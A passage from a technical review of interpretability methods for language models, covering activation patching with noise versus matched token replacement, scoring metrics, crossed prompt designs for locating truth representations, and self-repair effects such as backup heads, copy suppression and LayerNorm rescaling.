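All six combinations missed the other two name movers, L9H6 and L10H0. Zhang and Nanda then corrupted the two earlier names instead of the second "John". Five of the six combinations flagged all three name movers and no other helpful head, while replacement scored by probability flagged only L9H9. Changing which words were corrupted affected the results more than switching between noise and replacement.

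A likely reason is that the corrupted prompt no longer contained the right answer. Suppose it was "When Alice and Bob went to the store, John gave a drink to". Restoring an S-inhibition head brings back the signal about which name to avoid, but the name movers can't copy "Mary" from a prompt that doesn't contain it. Restoring a name mover's own output supplies "Mary" directly.

The other tasks do not point to a consistent bias in either method:

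- For factual recall, Zhang and Nanda used 145 matched pairs of prompts, such as one about the Eiffel Tower and one about Kinkakuji Temple in Kyoto. Restoring MLP layers at the subject's last token gave a clear peak around layer 16 under noise, but hardly any peak under replacement. Across window sizes, the peak under noise was two to five times as high.
- For addition and subtraction in GPT-J, replacement gave the sharper peak, by a factor of up to four. For multiplication, the two methods nearly matched.
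- For choosing a later year, both methods flagged five helpful heads by logit difference, and three of these were the same. Noise also flagged three harmful heads, and replacement flagged none.

However, different lists of components do not prove that the model uses different mechanisms. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) ran an automated circuit search 75 times on a copying task in five models, varying how common the copied tokens were in the training data. The circuits differed in structure, but connections specific to one token frequency band also helped in the others. In every model above 70 million parameters, a core of connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of circuit performance. Even repeated searches within one band gave different circuits. The experiments varied the tokens, not the type of corruption, but the same check would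 work for corruption if components found under noise were tested on matched prompts, and those found on matched prompts were tested under noise.

### Whether noise disrupts the model's normal computation

Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise gives the model's layers inputs unlike any they received in training. They describe their evidence, from the IOI task, as tentative.

One piece of it is the head L0H10, which normally attends from the second "John" to the first. Under noise this attention largely disappears, probably because the head is in the first layer and receives the noised embedding directly. That would explain why noise gives the head the wrong sign.

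The two corruptions also affect the name movers differently. On clean prompts, the name movers place an average of 0.58 of their attention on "Mary". Replacing the second "John" with "Mary" produces the same pattern with the names' roles switched. Under noise, the name movers divide their attention more evenly, with 0.26 on "Mary" and 0.21 on "John". This is weak evidence of disruption, since a model working normally might also divide its attention if it had no information about which name occurs twice.

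A repair experiment gives stronger evidence. When the researchers restored the S-inhibition heads after a replacement, the model recovered its full logit difference, with a normalised score of 1.04. After noise, the same repair brought the score to only 0.49. If noise had removed only the signal those heads carry, restoring them should have worked equally well in both cases, so noise presumably also disturbs what the name movers receive by other routes.

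Meng and colleagues had checked whether their results depended on the exact form of corruption. The results stayed substantially the same when they extended the noise to words after the subject, and noise that matched the average and spread of real embeddings was also strong enough to use. But these checks only compare one kind of noise with another, so they don't address Zhang and Nanda's objection.

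Noise causes a further problem in experiments about truth. Adding it to "Toronto" in "Toronto is in Canada" leaves the model with a statement about a subject it may not recognise, rather than a false statement. The clean and corrupted runs may then differ in whether the model recognises the city, as well as in whether it treats the statement as true. A component that detects familiar names could therefore have a large patching effect without representing whether the statement is true. Zhang and Nanda recommend replacing tokens with matched ones where possible, and using noise only where no matching tokens exist.

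### Patching several adjacent layers at once

Meng and colleagues found that restoring the output of a single MLP layer usually had a negligible effect, so they restored ten neighbouring layers together. For a typical prompt, the best group of ten raised the probability of the right word to 23.6%, close to the 27.0% the model gave it when the input was uncorrupted.

Zhang and Nanda compared the effect of patching a group of layers together with the sum of the effects of patching each layer alone. Using noise to corrupt the input and probability as the metric, as Meng and colleagues had, they found that the joint peak was 1.40 times the summed peak for groups of three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten. They suggest that patching a whole group keeps corrupted information from re-entering between the patched layers, and that several layers may also together perform a computation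 that none of them performs alone.

A peak "at layer 17" in such an experiment is therefore the effect of patching the group of layers centred on layer 17, so it doesn't show that layer 17 stores the fact. Zhang and Nanda advise patching single layers first, and grouping them only if the individual effects are small.

### How the choice of score changes the result

Strong corruption makes probability a poor score for finding harmful components, because a probability can't fall below zero. In the IOI experiment with "Mary" in place of the second "John", the correct name had an average probability of only 0.03 in the corrupted run, so no patch could lower that average by more than 0.03. A head had to lower it by about 0.027 to count as harmful, and the negative name mover L11H10 lowered it by 0.022. Noise left the probability at 0.13, so patching a harmful head could lower it further. When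 Zhang and Nanda replaced all three names with unrelated ones, the probability fell to 0.0005. Neither negative name mover could then be found using probability, but both could still be found using the logit difference.

The score can also change where in the prompt a fact appears to be processed. In the factual recall experiments, Zhang and Nanda summed the effects over all layers and compared the subject's last token with its middle tokens. Under noise, the last token had 1.74 times the effect of the middle tokens when measured by probability, but 0.77 times when measured by logit difference. Under replacement, the ratios were 4.33 and 1.22. The claim that the model processes facts mainly at the subject's last token therefore depends partly on measuring effects by probability.

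KL divergence registers any change in the output, including changes unrelated to the task. Accuracy misses contributions that don't change the model's answer. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend computing several scores, since this takes little extra work, and trusting the logit difference most when the results conflict.

They also mention scores taken inside the model, such as a probe's reading. In a study of truth, a researcher could patch an early component and measure the change in a truth probe's reading at a later layer. This score does not depend on the answer word, so the researcher could use it to find components that contribute to a truth signal even if the final label stays the same. Like any probe reading, though, it would not show that the model uses the signal.

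### When the corrupted run recovers the missing information

Patching assumes that the corrupted run lacks something that the clean run has. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, studied cases where a model answers correctly despite a corrupted prompt. They trained small attention-only models only on uncorrupted number sequences, such as 2, 4, 6, 8, and then corrupted some of the numbers. With 40% of the positions corrupted, the models still answered correctly half the time.

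In the 10-layer version, restoring a corrupted position at the first layer had about 20 times the effect of restoring an uncorrupted one. By the fourth or fifth layer, restoring the corrupted positions had almost no effect, less than restoring the uncorrupted ones. In runs that recovered, the state at the last position stayed close to its clean counterpart, with a cosine similarity (how closely two vectors point the same way) of about 0.95. In runs that failed, the similarity dropped to about 0.40 by the last layer.

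Five pretrained models with 1 to 32 billion parameters showed a similar shift from corrupted to uncorrupted positions. A corrupted run can therefore make up for missing information. A patch at a later layer may then have little effect simply because the two runs have become similar again.

This finding does not apply to most truth experiments, because all of Garg and Beck's corruptions left the right answer unchanged. The rest of a number sequence still determined the next number, and the language prompts kept the answer choices or the answer in the passage intact. Replacing "Toronto" with "Chicago" leaves nothing in the sentence that would let the model recover "Toronto". If noise is added to only one token of a longer name, the model may still identify the subject from the other tokens. Researchers can check for recovery before patching by comparing the clean and corrupted outputs, which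 should differ clearly.

### Prompt pairs for truth

Any single edit that changes the truth of a simple factual statement also changes something else. Replacing the city, as in the Toronto and Chicago prompts, changes both the subject and the correct label. In this experiment, Marks and Tegmark found that some of the influential hidden states were at the city name's tokens, and they think these probably encode the city. Replacing the country instead keeps the city the same but changes the asserted word and the correct label along with the truth. Changing an instruction from answering honestly to lying changes the expected answer but not the truth of the statement, so it can't reveal a component that carries only the truth judgement.

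Logical expressions avoid named entities. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) flips the truth value of an expression by changing one element, for example "or" to "and". The operator and the answer still change along with the truth value. For multiple-choice questions, the same paper reorders the options, which changes the correct letter but keeps the question and the passage.

Balancing a whole dataset also helps. When Marks and Tegmark generated false city statements, they used each country as often as it appeared in the true ones, so that ending in "China" did not make a statement more likely to be true or false. The position of the patch matters too. They sometimes found that the states at the last word of a statement grouped mainly by that word, regardless of whether the statement was true, so they took their states from the full stop after it.

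### A crossed design

Changing several factors separately and together can distinguish properties that no single pair of prompts can. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) does this for a letter-counting task by corrupting the word, the letter or both. A version for truth can combine two cities, Toronto and Tokyo, with two countries, Canada and Japan, to make two true statements and two false ones. Each statement appears once with the rule "write A if the statement is true and B if it is false" and once with the reverse rule. Neutral letters are better labels than TRUE and FALSE here because reversing those words would resemble an instruction to lie.

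Let *c* be +1 for Toronto and −1 for Tokyo, *k* be +1 for Canada and −1 for Japan, and *r* be +1 if A means true and −1 if A means false. Then

truth: *t* = *c* × *k*

answer: *a* = *t* × *r* = *c* × *k* × *r*,

where *t* = +1 means that the statement is true and *a* = +1 means that the correct answer is A. Because truth is the product of city and country, changing it always requires changing exactly one of them. Comparing several pairs gets around this.

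Every patch in the table goes into the run on "Toronto is in Japan" where A means true. Without the patch, the model answers B. Each cell shows whether the patch should change the answer to A if the state carries only the property named in the column and later layers use that property.

| Prompt that supplies the state | City | Country | Truth | Label rule | Answer word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
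| Toronto is in Canada; A for true | no | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Tokyo is in Japan; A for true | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| Tokyo is in Canada; A for true | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Toronto is in Japan; A for false | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| Toronto is in Canada; A for false | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Tokyo is in Japan; A for false | yes | no | yes | yes | no |
| Tokyo is in Canada; A for false | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |

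Source runs with true statements under the reversed rule can distinguish a state that carries truth from one that carries only the answer word. The model answers B in these runs, so patching in a state that carries only the answer word leaves the answer at B, while patching in a state that carries truth changes it to A. Using both true statements rules out a state that carries only the city or only the country. A state that carries the label rule would also change the answer to A, but a source run with the false statement "Toronto is in Japan" under the reversed rule can distinguish it from a truth state. The label-rule state would still change the answer to A, while the truth state would have no effect.

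Real states may carry several properties, and patching between all pairs of prompts makes it possible to estimate how much each contributes. Each of the eight prompts can supply or receive the state, which gives 64 combinations. Let *L* be the logit of A minus the logit of B after the patch, and let the subscripts *S* and *D* mark the source and receiving prompts. If the state carries truth, *L* should follow *t_S* × *r_D*, because the receiving run applies its own label rule to the source's truth value. If the state carries the answer word, *L* should follow *t_S* × *r_S*. Multiplying *L* by each product and averaging over the 64 combinations gives the size of each contribution, because the products are uncorrelated across the full set.

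Suppose, with invented numbers, that *L* = 3(*t_S* × *r_D*) + 1(*t_S* × *r_S*). The averages are then 3 for truth and 1 for the answer word. If every prompt used the same rule, *r_S* and *r_D* would be equal, and the experiment would show only the sum of the two effects, 4.

The design still can't distinguish a truth judgement from a state that carries both the city and the country, if later layers compare the two. Such a state would make *L* follow *c_S* × *k_S* × *r_D*, which equals *t_S* × *r_D*. It can help to use a source statement that contains neither a city nor a country, such as "Seventy-four is larger than sixty-one". If its state changes the answer to A, and the state from a false comparison doesn't, that is evidence for a truth signal shared across topics. If this pattern doesn't appear, the result is harder to interpret, because the model might track truth separately for each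 topic or the unfamiliar state might disrupt the run.

In these statements, truth also coincides with close association, since Toronto is associated with Canada and Tokyo with Japan. Marks and Tegmark suggest that models may represent such associations separately from truth. Adding "not" separates truth from association, because "Toronto is not in Japan" is true even though Toronto and Japan are not closely associated. The statements without "not" can include a filler word such as "now" to keep the token positions aligned.

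Putting the label rule after the statement is another safeguard. Information in these models flows only forwards, so if nothing before the statement reveals the rule, the states at the statement's tokens cannot contain the correct letter. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, found a related separation between the winning option and its letter in multiple-choice questions. They trained probes to identify the winning option in two models, then reassigned the letters while keeping the options in place. Immediately after the last option, the probes could still read the position of the winning content in the middle layers, but not its new letter. The letter became readable only in later layers, near the point where the model answers. These are probe results, so they show only when the information is available.

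## Deletion experiments: later components that make up for a removed one

The simplest test of whether a model needs a component is to delete it and see how the output changes. But the later layers then receive a different residual stream, and their outputs can change to offset part of the deletion's effect. Researchers call this self-repair. It can make a component look dispensable even though the intact model relies on it.

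### Measuring self-repair

Self-repair is the gap between two measurements, the direct effect and the total effect of deletion.

A component's direct effect is its effect on a logit that doesn't pass through later components. Researchers can calculate it from an ordinary run, without deleting anything, because the final residual stream at the last position is the sum of the token's embedding and everything the components have added there. As long as the final normalisation step stays fixed, each logit is also a sum, and a component's direct effect is its term in that sum.

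The total effect of deletion is the change in the output when the component is gone and all later layers recompute their outputs. (In the analysis of noising and denoising, "total effect" meant the change from swapping the whole input.)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a head contributes 2.0 to the logit difference between TRUE and FALSE. If nothing later responded to the deletion, the logit difference would fall by 2.0. If it falls by only 0.6, the later computation has made up the other 1.4. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define the quantity as

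self-repair = (change in output) − (change in the deleted component's direct effect) = −0.6 − (−2.0) = 1.4.

The formula uses the logit of the correct next token rather than a logit difference. Its second term, the direct effect, depends on what replaces the component. Replacing it with zeros removes its full contribution of 2.0, but a state resampled from another prompt might contribute 0.3 of its own. The direct effect would then be only −1.7, and the repair would be 1.1.

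The formula suits components that write to the output but works badly for those that act earlier. For example, the hidden state at a statement's full stop affects the next word only through later components, because attention heads have to carry its content to the last position. Since it has no direct effect, the formula can give a negative value when it is deleted, even if some repair takes place.

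### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

The first known case of self-repair involved the backup name movers in GPT-2 small. When Wang and colleagues replaced the name movers' outputs with averages over sentences with unrelated names, the backups limited the drop in performance to 5%. The eight backups differed in how they behaved before the deletion. Four already behaved much like name movers, two attended equally to both names and copied them, one favoured the first mention of the subject, and one seemed to copy the subjects of clauses.

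Backups of this kind can make an incomplete description of a circuit look complete. Wang and colleagues describe a model with two identical circuits in parallel, either of which is enough for the right answer. A description that includes only one of them performs as well as the whole model. The omission shows up only when the researcher removes the same components from the description and the model, because the description then fails while the model still answers correctly. They therefore call a circuit complete only if it still matches the full model when any subset of the circuit's components is removed from both. A set of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so they could only test a sample.

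Wang and colleagues (2022) guessed that dropout caused the backup components in GPT-2. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training, which rewards the network for coping without them. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found the same self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model that was trained without dropout, from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. Self-repair therefore doesn't require dropout, although dropout may still have contributed to it in GPT-2.

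McGrath and colleagues used 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They deleted one whole attention or MLP layer at a time at the last position by replacing its output with that layer's output from other prompts, using 15 alternative prompts to average out the noise. They then measured the logit of the intact model's top answer. For most layers and prompts, the deletion lowered this logit by less than the layer's direct effect, although one would expect it to fall by at least that much, since a deletion can also disrupt later layers.

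"The Hydra Effect: Emergent Self-repair in Language Model Computations" gives examples in which deleting one attention layer made a later one contribute more. Deleting the attention heads of layer 18, for instance, made those of layer 20 push the output more strongly towards the answer, while the other attention layers hardly changed. The paper calls this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when it lost one.

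In the intact model, by contrast, many late MLP layers lowered the logit of the preferred answer, partly erasing what the attention layers had written. When an attention layer stopped promoting the answer, these MLP layers lowered its logit less. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. When the researchers deleted the attention heads of layer 23 of 32, the response explained 92% of the variance in the later layers' direct effects, and nearly all of it came from MLP layers that erased less.

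A simplified model by McGrath and colleagues shows why the distinction matters. Suppose that a component writes *x* and that a later component can respond:

- With complete erasure, the later component always writes −*x*. The output is 0 before the deletion and 0 after it.
- With a perfect backup, the later component writes nothing while *x* is present and writes *x* itself when *x* is missing. The output is *x* before the deletion and *x* after it.

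Deleting the first component has no effect whether a later component erases its output or acts as its backup. This correctly reflects the first component's net contribution in the erasure case, which was zero, but it is misleading in the backup case, because the intact model got its whole answer from that component.

### Copy suppression

One attention head in GPT-2 small shows how erasure works in detail. Head L10H7 is one of the two negative name movers in the IOI circuit. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, found that it has the same main role in ordinary web text. With the prompt "All's fair in love and", it works as follows:

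1. Earlier components predict a word that has already occurred, here "love".
2. L10H7 attends from the last position back to the earlier "love".
3. It writes against "love" in the output, which makes other continuations, such as "war", more probable.

McDougall and colleagues checked the second and third steps in the head's weights. For 95.72% of the tokens in the vocabulary, a prediction of the token matched that same token in the context better than any other. For 84.70%, the token was among the ten that the head suppressed most when attending to it. When they removed everything the head does except copy suppression, it kept 76.9% of its effect on the model's output distribution.

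This mechanism produces self-repair without any backup component. If a researcher deletes the name movers, nothing predicts "Mary" strongly, so L10H7 has less to suppress and lowers the score of "Mary" by less. McDougall and colleagues recorded each later head's direct effect before and after deleting the name movers, and divided each head's change by the total change. The two negative heads accounted for 39% of the total.

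Most of the rest came from backup heads. When the name movers copy a name, the negative heads attend to it more, but the backup heads attend to it less. Deleting the name movers therefore makes the backup heads attend more to "Mary" and copy it. It is less clear what the backup heads detect. For most of them, removing the part of the name movers' output that directly raises the logit of "Mary" made little difference, so they must respond to some other part of that output.

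*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) also separates the two responses, in Pythia-410M, an open research model. One experiment deleted ten retrieval heads, which fetch information from earlier in the prompt, one by one. As it did so, the net contribution of the backup heads grew and copy suppression fell towards zero. A second experiment cut only the direct path from the retrieval heads to certain later heads. The copy-suppression heads still suppressed the answer less, but the contribution of the selected backup heads barely grew. Part of the signal that triggers the backup heads may therefore travel through other components, and a researcher who patches only the direct path could miss it.

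### Single heads on ordinary text

The experiments on Chinchilla removed entire layers, and those on IOI used one kind of artificial sentence. Rushing and Nanda instead deleted single heads on general text. In their main experiment, they ran Pythia-1B on a million tokens of its training text and replaced each head's output with that head's output on unrelated text. Many heads showed self-repair, even in the last layer. Many heads in the later layers of models from other families and of other sizes did too.

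The repair was usually imperfect, so on average deleting a head still hurt performance, though by less than the head's direct effect. Repair is less of a problem when researchers only need to sort components into important and unimportant ones, because a few components usually matter far more than the rest and stand out even if repair hides part of their effect. Components near the cutoff are easier to misclassify, because the amount of repair differs from head to head.

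Repair was also noisy. For the same head in Pythia-410M, it could be close to zero on one token and larger than the head's whole direct effect on another, so that deleting the head improved the prediction. For some heads with clear direct effects, the size of that effect on a token hardly predicted how much deleting the head would worsen the prediction. An average such as "70% repaired" may therefore not describe any single prompt well.

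### How rescaling and neurons restore the loss

Rushing and Nanda traced part of the repair to the final LayerNorm, which many analyses ignore. Just before the final matrix produces the logits, this normalisation divides the residual stream by a scale *S* proportional to the stream's length.

Suppose that a head in the last layer writes in roughly the same direction as the rest of the stream. Deleting it makes the stream shorter, so the scale falls from *S* to a smaller value *S′*. The model now divides by a smaller number, which enlarges everything that remains. The change in the correct token's logit is

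Δlogit = (*S*/*S′* − 1) × logit + (*S*/*S′*) × ΔDE,

where "logit" is the value before deletion, measured from the average logit, and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. With invented numbers, let the logit be 15, the head's direct effect 0.5 and *S*/*S′* 1.02. Then

Δlogit = 0.02 × 15 + 1.02 × (−0.5) = 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21.

Deleting the head lowers the logit by 0.21 instead of 0.5, because a 2% change in scale makes up for the other 0.29. Such a small change can have this much effect because it applies to the whole logit, which is much larger than one head's contribution.

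Rushing and Nanda tested this on a last-layer head of Pythia-160M, using the 2% of tokens where the head had the largest direct effect. Replacing the head's output with a resampled one lowered the scale on 90.66% of those tokens. An average lowered it on 98.75%, and zeros lowered it on all of them. Across many layers and models, rescaling made up for around 30% of a head's direct effect. They treat that figure as rough because they had to cap extreme values to calculate it.

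Rescaling matters less for true/false prompts scored by logit difference. It multiplies the logits of TRUE and FALSE by the same factor, so it cannot reverse the answer, and when *S*/*S′* is 1.02 it changes a difference of 4 only to 4.08. Self-repair through LayerNorm is therefore not evidence that the model holds a second copy of the judgement.

The other mechanism involves MLP neurons that behave like copy-suppression heads. Suppose a head adds 2.0 to a token's score and a later neuron, which reads the head's output, subtracts 1.4, for a net contribution of 0.6. Deleting the head also reduces the neuron's output to 0, so the score falls by 0.6 rather than 2.0. The measured self-repair is therefore 1.4, although no component has taken over the head's function. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) claims more generally that compensation is opposition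 that was already present before the deletion.

A few neurons account for much of this compensation on any one token. Rushing and Nanda deleted one late head in Llama-7B and measured how the 11,008 neurons in the final MLP layer responded. On over 40% of the tokens where the head mattered most, a single neuron restored at least 10% of the head's direct effect. But the neurons that compensate differ between prompts. In a similar test on Pythia-160M, each neuron was among the ten with the largest compensating effect on at most 16% of tokens. Rushing and Nanda also suspect that about 40% of the neurons in the final layer change slightly and that these changes largely cancel out, so the few strong neurons are only part of the response.

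Both mechanisms could be by-products of how transformers compute, rather than safeguards that training has produced. Rushing and Nanda also discuss a more general explanation, the iterative inference hypothesis, in which each layer corrects remaining errors in a draft answer held in the residual stream. If an early head fails to copy a name, a later head can do it. They report that some backup name movers copy names in ordinary text, without any deletion, which supports the hypothesis. They also have the impression that induction heads, which help continue repeated sequences, do not get repaired, which counts against it. Self-repair may therefore be common among late components that write an answer and rarer among those that supply information to them.

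### Conditional co-ablation

Deleting heads one at a time cannot reveal a perfect backup, because the backup does nothing until the main component is gone. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, therefore delete every candidate twice, once in the intact model and once after removing a chosen set of primary heads. Their score, CoAx, is

CoAx(*u*) = (effect of deleting *u* after the primary heads are gone) − (effect of deleting *u* in the intact model).

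Subtracting a head's effect in the intact model from its effect after the primary heads are deleted removes whatever importance the head already had. A hypothetical backup head with an effect of 0 in the intact model and 1 after the deletion would score 1. A head with an effect of 1 in both conditions would score 0, as would a head with no effect in either. The increase in a backup's effect combines all of its interaction effects with the removed heads.

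The method doesn't require correct answers. It measures the effect of a deletion as the variance of the logit changes across the vocabulary, with each token weighted by its probability in the clean run. A deletion that raises all logits equally has a variance of 0, which is the right score because the output probabilities don't change.

Gong and colleagues tested CoAx on IOI in GPT-2 small. They used the three name movers as the primary heads and tested how well CoAx picked out the eight known backups among the remaining 141 heads. They report the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head. A random ranking gives 0.5 and a perfect one gives 1.

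| Ranking of heads | Runs it uses | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of deleting the head alone | intact model | 0.603 |
| Best gradient-based estimate | intact model | 0.665 |
| Effect of deleting the head | name movers removed | 0.758 |
| Growth in that effect (CoAx) | both | 0.941 |

Two control experiments make it unlikely that CoAx merely finds heads that react to any damage. In the first, Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth and in how much their removal disrupted the model. With these as the primary heads, the AUC fell to 0.40. In the second, they held the LayerNorm scales at their clean values and the AUC rose to 0.983, so rescaling doesn't explain the result.

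They also tested whether the heads that CoAx selects compensate for removed heads. On their prompts, removing the name movers lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the known backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. They then removed the name movers again but forced the backups to keep the outputs they had in the intact model. This lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57. Fixing the outputs of the eight heads with the highest CoAx scores in the same way lowered it by 0.90. Removing the name movers and the known backups together had 1.9 times the effect of removing each group separately and adding the results.

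The AUC of 0.941 is less independent than it looks, because Wang and colleagues had identified the backups by removing the name movers and seeing which heads then had the most direct influence on the output. A score based on that change in direct influence reaches 0.971, higher than CoAx, but it requires knowing which two names to compare. In noising experiments, Vaidyanathan and colleagues also found that the effects of three of these backups barely grew, so the choice of replacement and score may affect the result.

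The evidence for CoAx is weaker beyond the known backups. Gong and colleagues compared it with a direct measurement of repair in 12 held-out cases, drawn from IOI and from the continuation of repeated sequences. The rankings correlated in the expected direction in 11 cases, but the average correlation was only 0.123. In eight other models, they used CoAx to add missing heads to a circuit that continues repeated sequences. The heads it chose did better than random heads in every model, but better than the next-strongest induction heads in only five.

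The method takes little enough compute to use on large models, since it needs only two runs per candidate beyond the two reference runs. Its main limitation is that the researcher must already know which heads to remove.

### A search that found no backup

Self-repair doesn't occur in every circuit. In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) studied how GPT-2 small, Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 4B choose between animate and inanimate words. For example, "The bridge was inspected by the" calls for a person, such as an engineer, while "The bridge was flooded by the" calls for something like a storm. They subtracted the average logit of more than 400 inanimate nouns from that of about as many nouns for people, and looked for the connections that produce the difference.

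In each model, the researchers used gradients to rank the connections between components and kept the smallest set that recovered at least 85% of the effect. They then deleted connections by replacing clean activations with corrupted ones. Deleting the top 20 left less than 6% of the effect in every model, while deleting any of the other sets of 20 high-ranking connections that they tried left at least 58%.

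Punzo and colleagues looked for a backup by removing the whole circuit and repeating the search on what remained. The best new circuit recovered less than 0.05% of the effect in each of the four models. When they removed only the top 20 connections, the best new circuits recovered between 1.6% and 5.6% of the effect, hardly more than remained without a new search.

This is good evidence against a compact second circuit that works when the first is removed. As Punzo and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't rule out a backup spread thinly over many connections, or one that only another measure or dataset would reveal. The search also removed a lot at once, including one of the highest-ranked connections, which runs from the input to the first MLP layer. A later backup might depend on the information that passes through it. The IOI backups would probably fail a similar test, since they too depend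 on information from earlier heads about which name to avoid. Removing only the last components that write the animate or inanimate preference would be a closer comparison with the name-mover experiment.

### What a small deletion effect means for a belief

A component may still carry a belief even if deleting it barely changes a model's true/false answers. If two heads, P and Q, form an OR for the verdict on a statement, either one is enough to produce that verdict, so deleting them one at a time gives both the same score as heads that do nothing.

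Testing all pairs of heads would find two that are redundant with each other, but it would miss them if a third head were also redundant. The number of pairs also grows quickly, from 10,296 in GPT-2 small, which has 144 heads, to 499,500 in a model with 1,000 heads. CoAx reduces the work if a researcher has already found one of the heads by another method, such as denoising, which is sensitive to this kind of redundancy. With P as the primary head, Q's effect grows from zero, which makes Q easy to identify.

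The choice of primary heads determines what kind of backup such a search can find. If a researcher removes the heads that write TRUE, the heads whose effects grow may just be other heads that can write TRUE. They could all read the same judgement from an earlier layer, as the name movers and their backups depend on the same earlier signals. To look for a second source of the judgement, the researcher would have to start by removing components that still carry the truth judgement when the label rule changes, as in the crossed design.

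Suppose a head has a direct effect of 2.0, but deleting it has a total effect of only 0.6. The difference of 1.4 could arise because another head now supplies the verdict (a backup) or because neurons that opposed the first head now do so less (erasers). Only a backup is evidence of a redundant route. Researchers can tell the two apart by recording the later components' direct effects before and after the deletion. A backup may start pushing towards the right answer or push harder than before, whereas an eraser pushes less strongly against it. Keeping the LayerNorm scale fixed removes the contribution from rescaling.

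Almost all of these measurements concern the next word. McGrath and colleagues leave open whether later layers restore the missing information itself or only its effect on the logits. After a deletion, a model might still answer TRUE but lose a truth signal that it would have used to make a recommendation. To check, a researcher could delete the component, apply a truth probe at a later layer, and test the model on a question whose answer contains neither TRUE nor FALSE.

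## Graded interventions on true/false verdicts: is the compensation there beforehand?

Deleting a component shows how a model behaves with it and without it, but nothing in between. A later unit that switches on only when the component disappears can therefore give the same result as one that was responding to it all along. To tell these apart, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu weakened a model's true/false signal in steps and measured later units at each step in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*. They conclude that later units already oppose the signal in the intact model, and that apparent self-repair is this opposition easing as the signal weakens.

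### The task and the core neurons

The statements came from the set of facts released by Meng and colleagues. For each true statement, the researchers made a false partner by substituting another answer of the same kind. For example, "Toronto is in Canada" would be paired with "Toronto is in Japan". The prompt asks whether the statement is true or false and ends with "Answer:". The verdict margin is the average logit across several spellings of the right label minus the same average for the wrong label.

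The study covers instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. It uses only pairs in which the model labelled both statements correctly, which left 478 to 598 pairs per model.

Ahmad and colleagues used the models' weights to choose which units to study. An MLP neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by its activation, and the model's final matrix shows which tokens that vector promotes and suppresses. The researchers picked neurons, and directions within the outputs of attention heads and MLP layers, that strongly promote or suppress words for truth or falsity in any language. They then patched these units and identified one or two neurons per model as the core of the verdict.

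Exchanging the core's activations between the two statements of a pair reduced the total effect by 52.7% to 56.6%. In Llama, for example, it fell from 7.78 to 3.67. This percentage is easy to misread because the exchange makes the core push towards the wrong answer in both runs, which reduces the total effect about twice as much as if the core pushed in neither direction. On the normalised scale, where swapping the whole input counts as 1, noising the core in a single run has an average effect of only 0.26 to 0.28. This is large for one or two neurons, but most of the verdict comes from elsewhere, and the average margin still favoured the right answer in all four models.

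### The dose scale

The dose expresses how much of a pair's true/false contrast the core still carries. Let *p* be a core neuron's activation on the prompt and *q* its activation on the partner statement. Setting the neuron to a value *v* gives

dose = (2*v* − *p* − *q*) / (*p* − *q*).

At +1 the neuron keeps its clean activation, and at −1 it takes the partner's activation, which is ordinary noising. At 0 it takes the midpoint of the two, which carries no information about which statement the model is reading. The researchers also tested +½ and −½, and went past the partner's activation to −3, −5 and −7.

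Every standard deletion method corresponds to some dose, but the researcher doesn't choose which. Suppose a core neuron has an activation of 5 on the true statement and 1 on the false one.

| Replacement | Value | Dose on the true statement | Dose on the false statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −1.5 | +1.5 |
| Average over the dataset | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Resampled from another true statement | 4 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
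| Resampled from another false statement | 1 | −1 | +1 |

Setting the neuron to zero more than reverses its signal on the true statement but strengthens it on the false one. Resampling can leave the neuron unchanged or reverse its signal, depending on the statement drawn. The doses also differ between pairs. If the activations were instead 3 on the true statement and 2 on the false one, setting the neuron to zero would give the true statement a dose of −5, while using the dataset average would give it a dose of +1, leaving it unchanged.

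Mean ablation is neutral on average if the dataset is balanced, but in the study's data it gave some prompts doses of up to 5.1 in either direction. In GPT-2 small, it put the name mover L9H9 outside the range from −1 to +1 on 8% of prompt pairs, and L9H6 on 40%. Some of the variation that Rushing and Nanda saw in self-repair could therefore come from variation in dose. Ahmad and colleagues leave open whether this accounts for self-repair in tasks other than IOI.

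### Measuring a later unit inside the altered run

To find out what a later unit contributes at a given dose, the researchers patch it while the core is already altered:

1. Run the true statement with the core at the chosen dose, and record the verdict margin.
2. Run the false partner with its own core at the same dose, and store the later unit's activation.
3. Repeat the run on the true statement, but give the later unit the stored activation.
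4. Subtract the new margin from the margin in step 1.

A unit's contribution is positive if it supports the right verdict in that run and negative if it opposes it. One neuron in layer 38 of Gemma, which promotes the word "wrong", goes from opposing the right verdict to supporting it. In the clean run, patching it raised the margin on true statements by 1.42, so its contribution was −1.42. With the core at −1, patching it lowered the margin from 1.55 to 1.08, so its contribution was +0.47.

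The study's main claim is that between −1 and +1 these contributions follow a straight line,

contribution = own + γ × dose.

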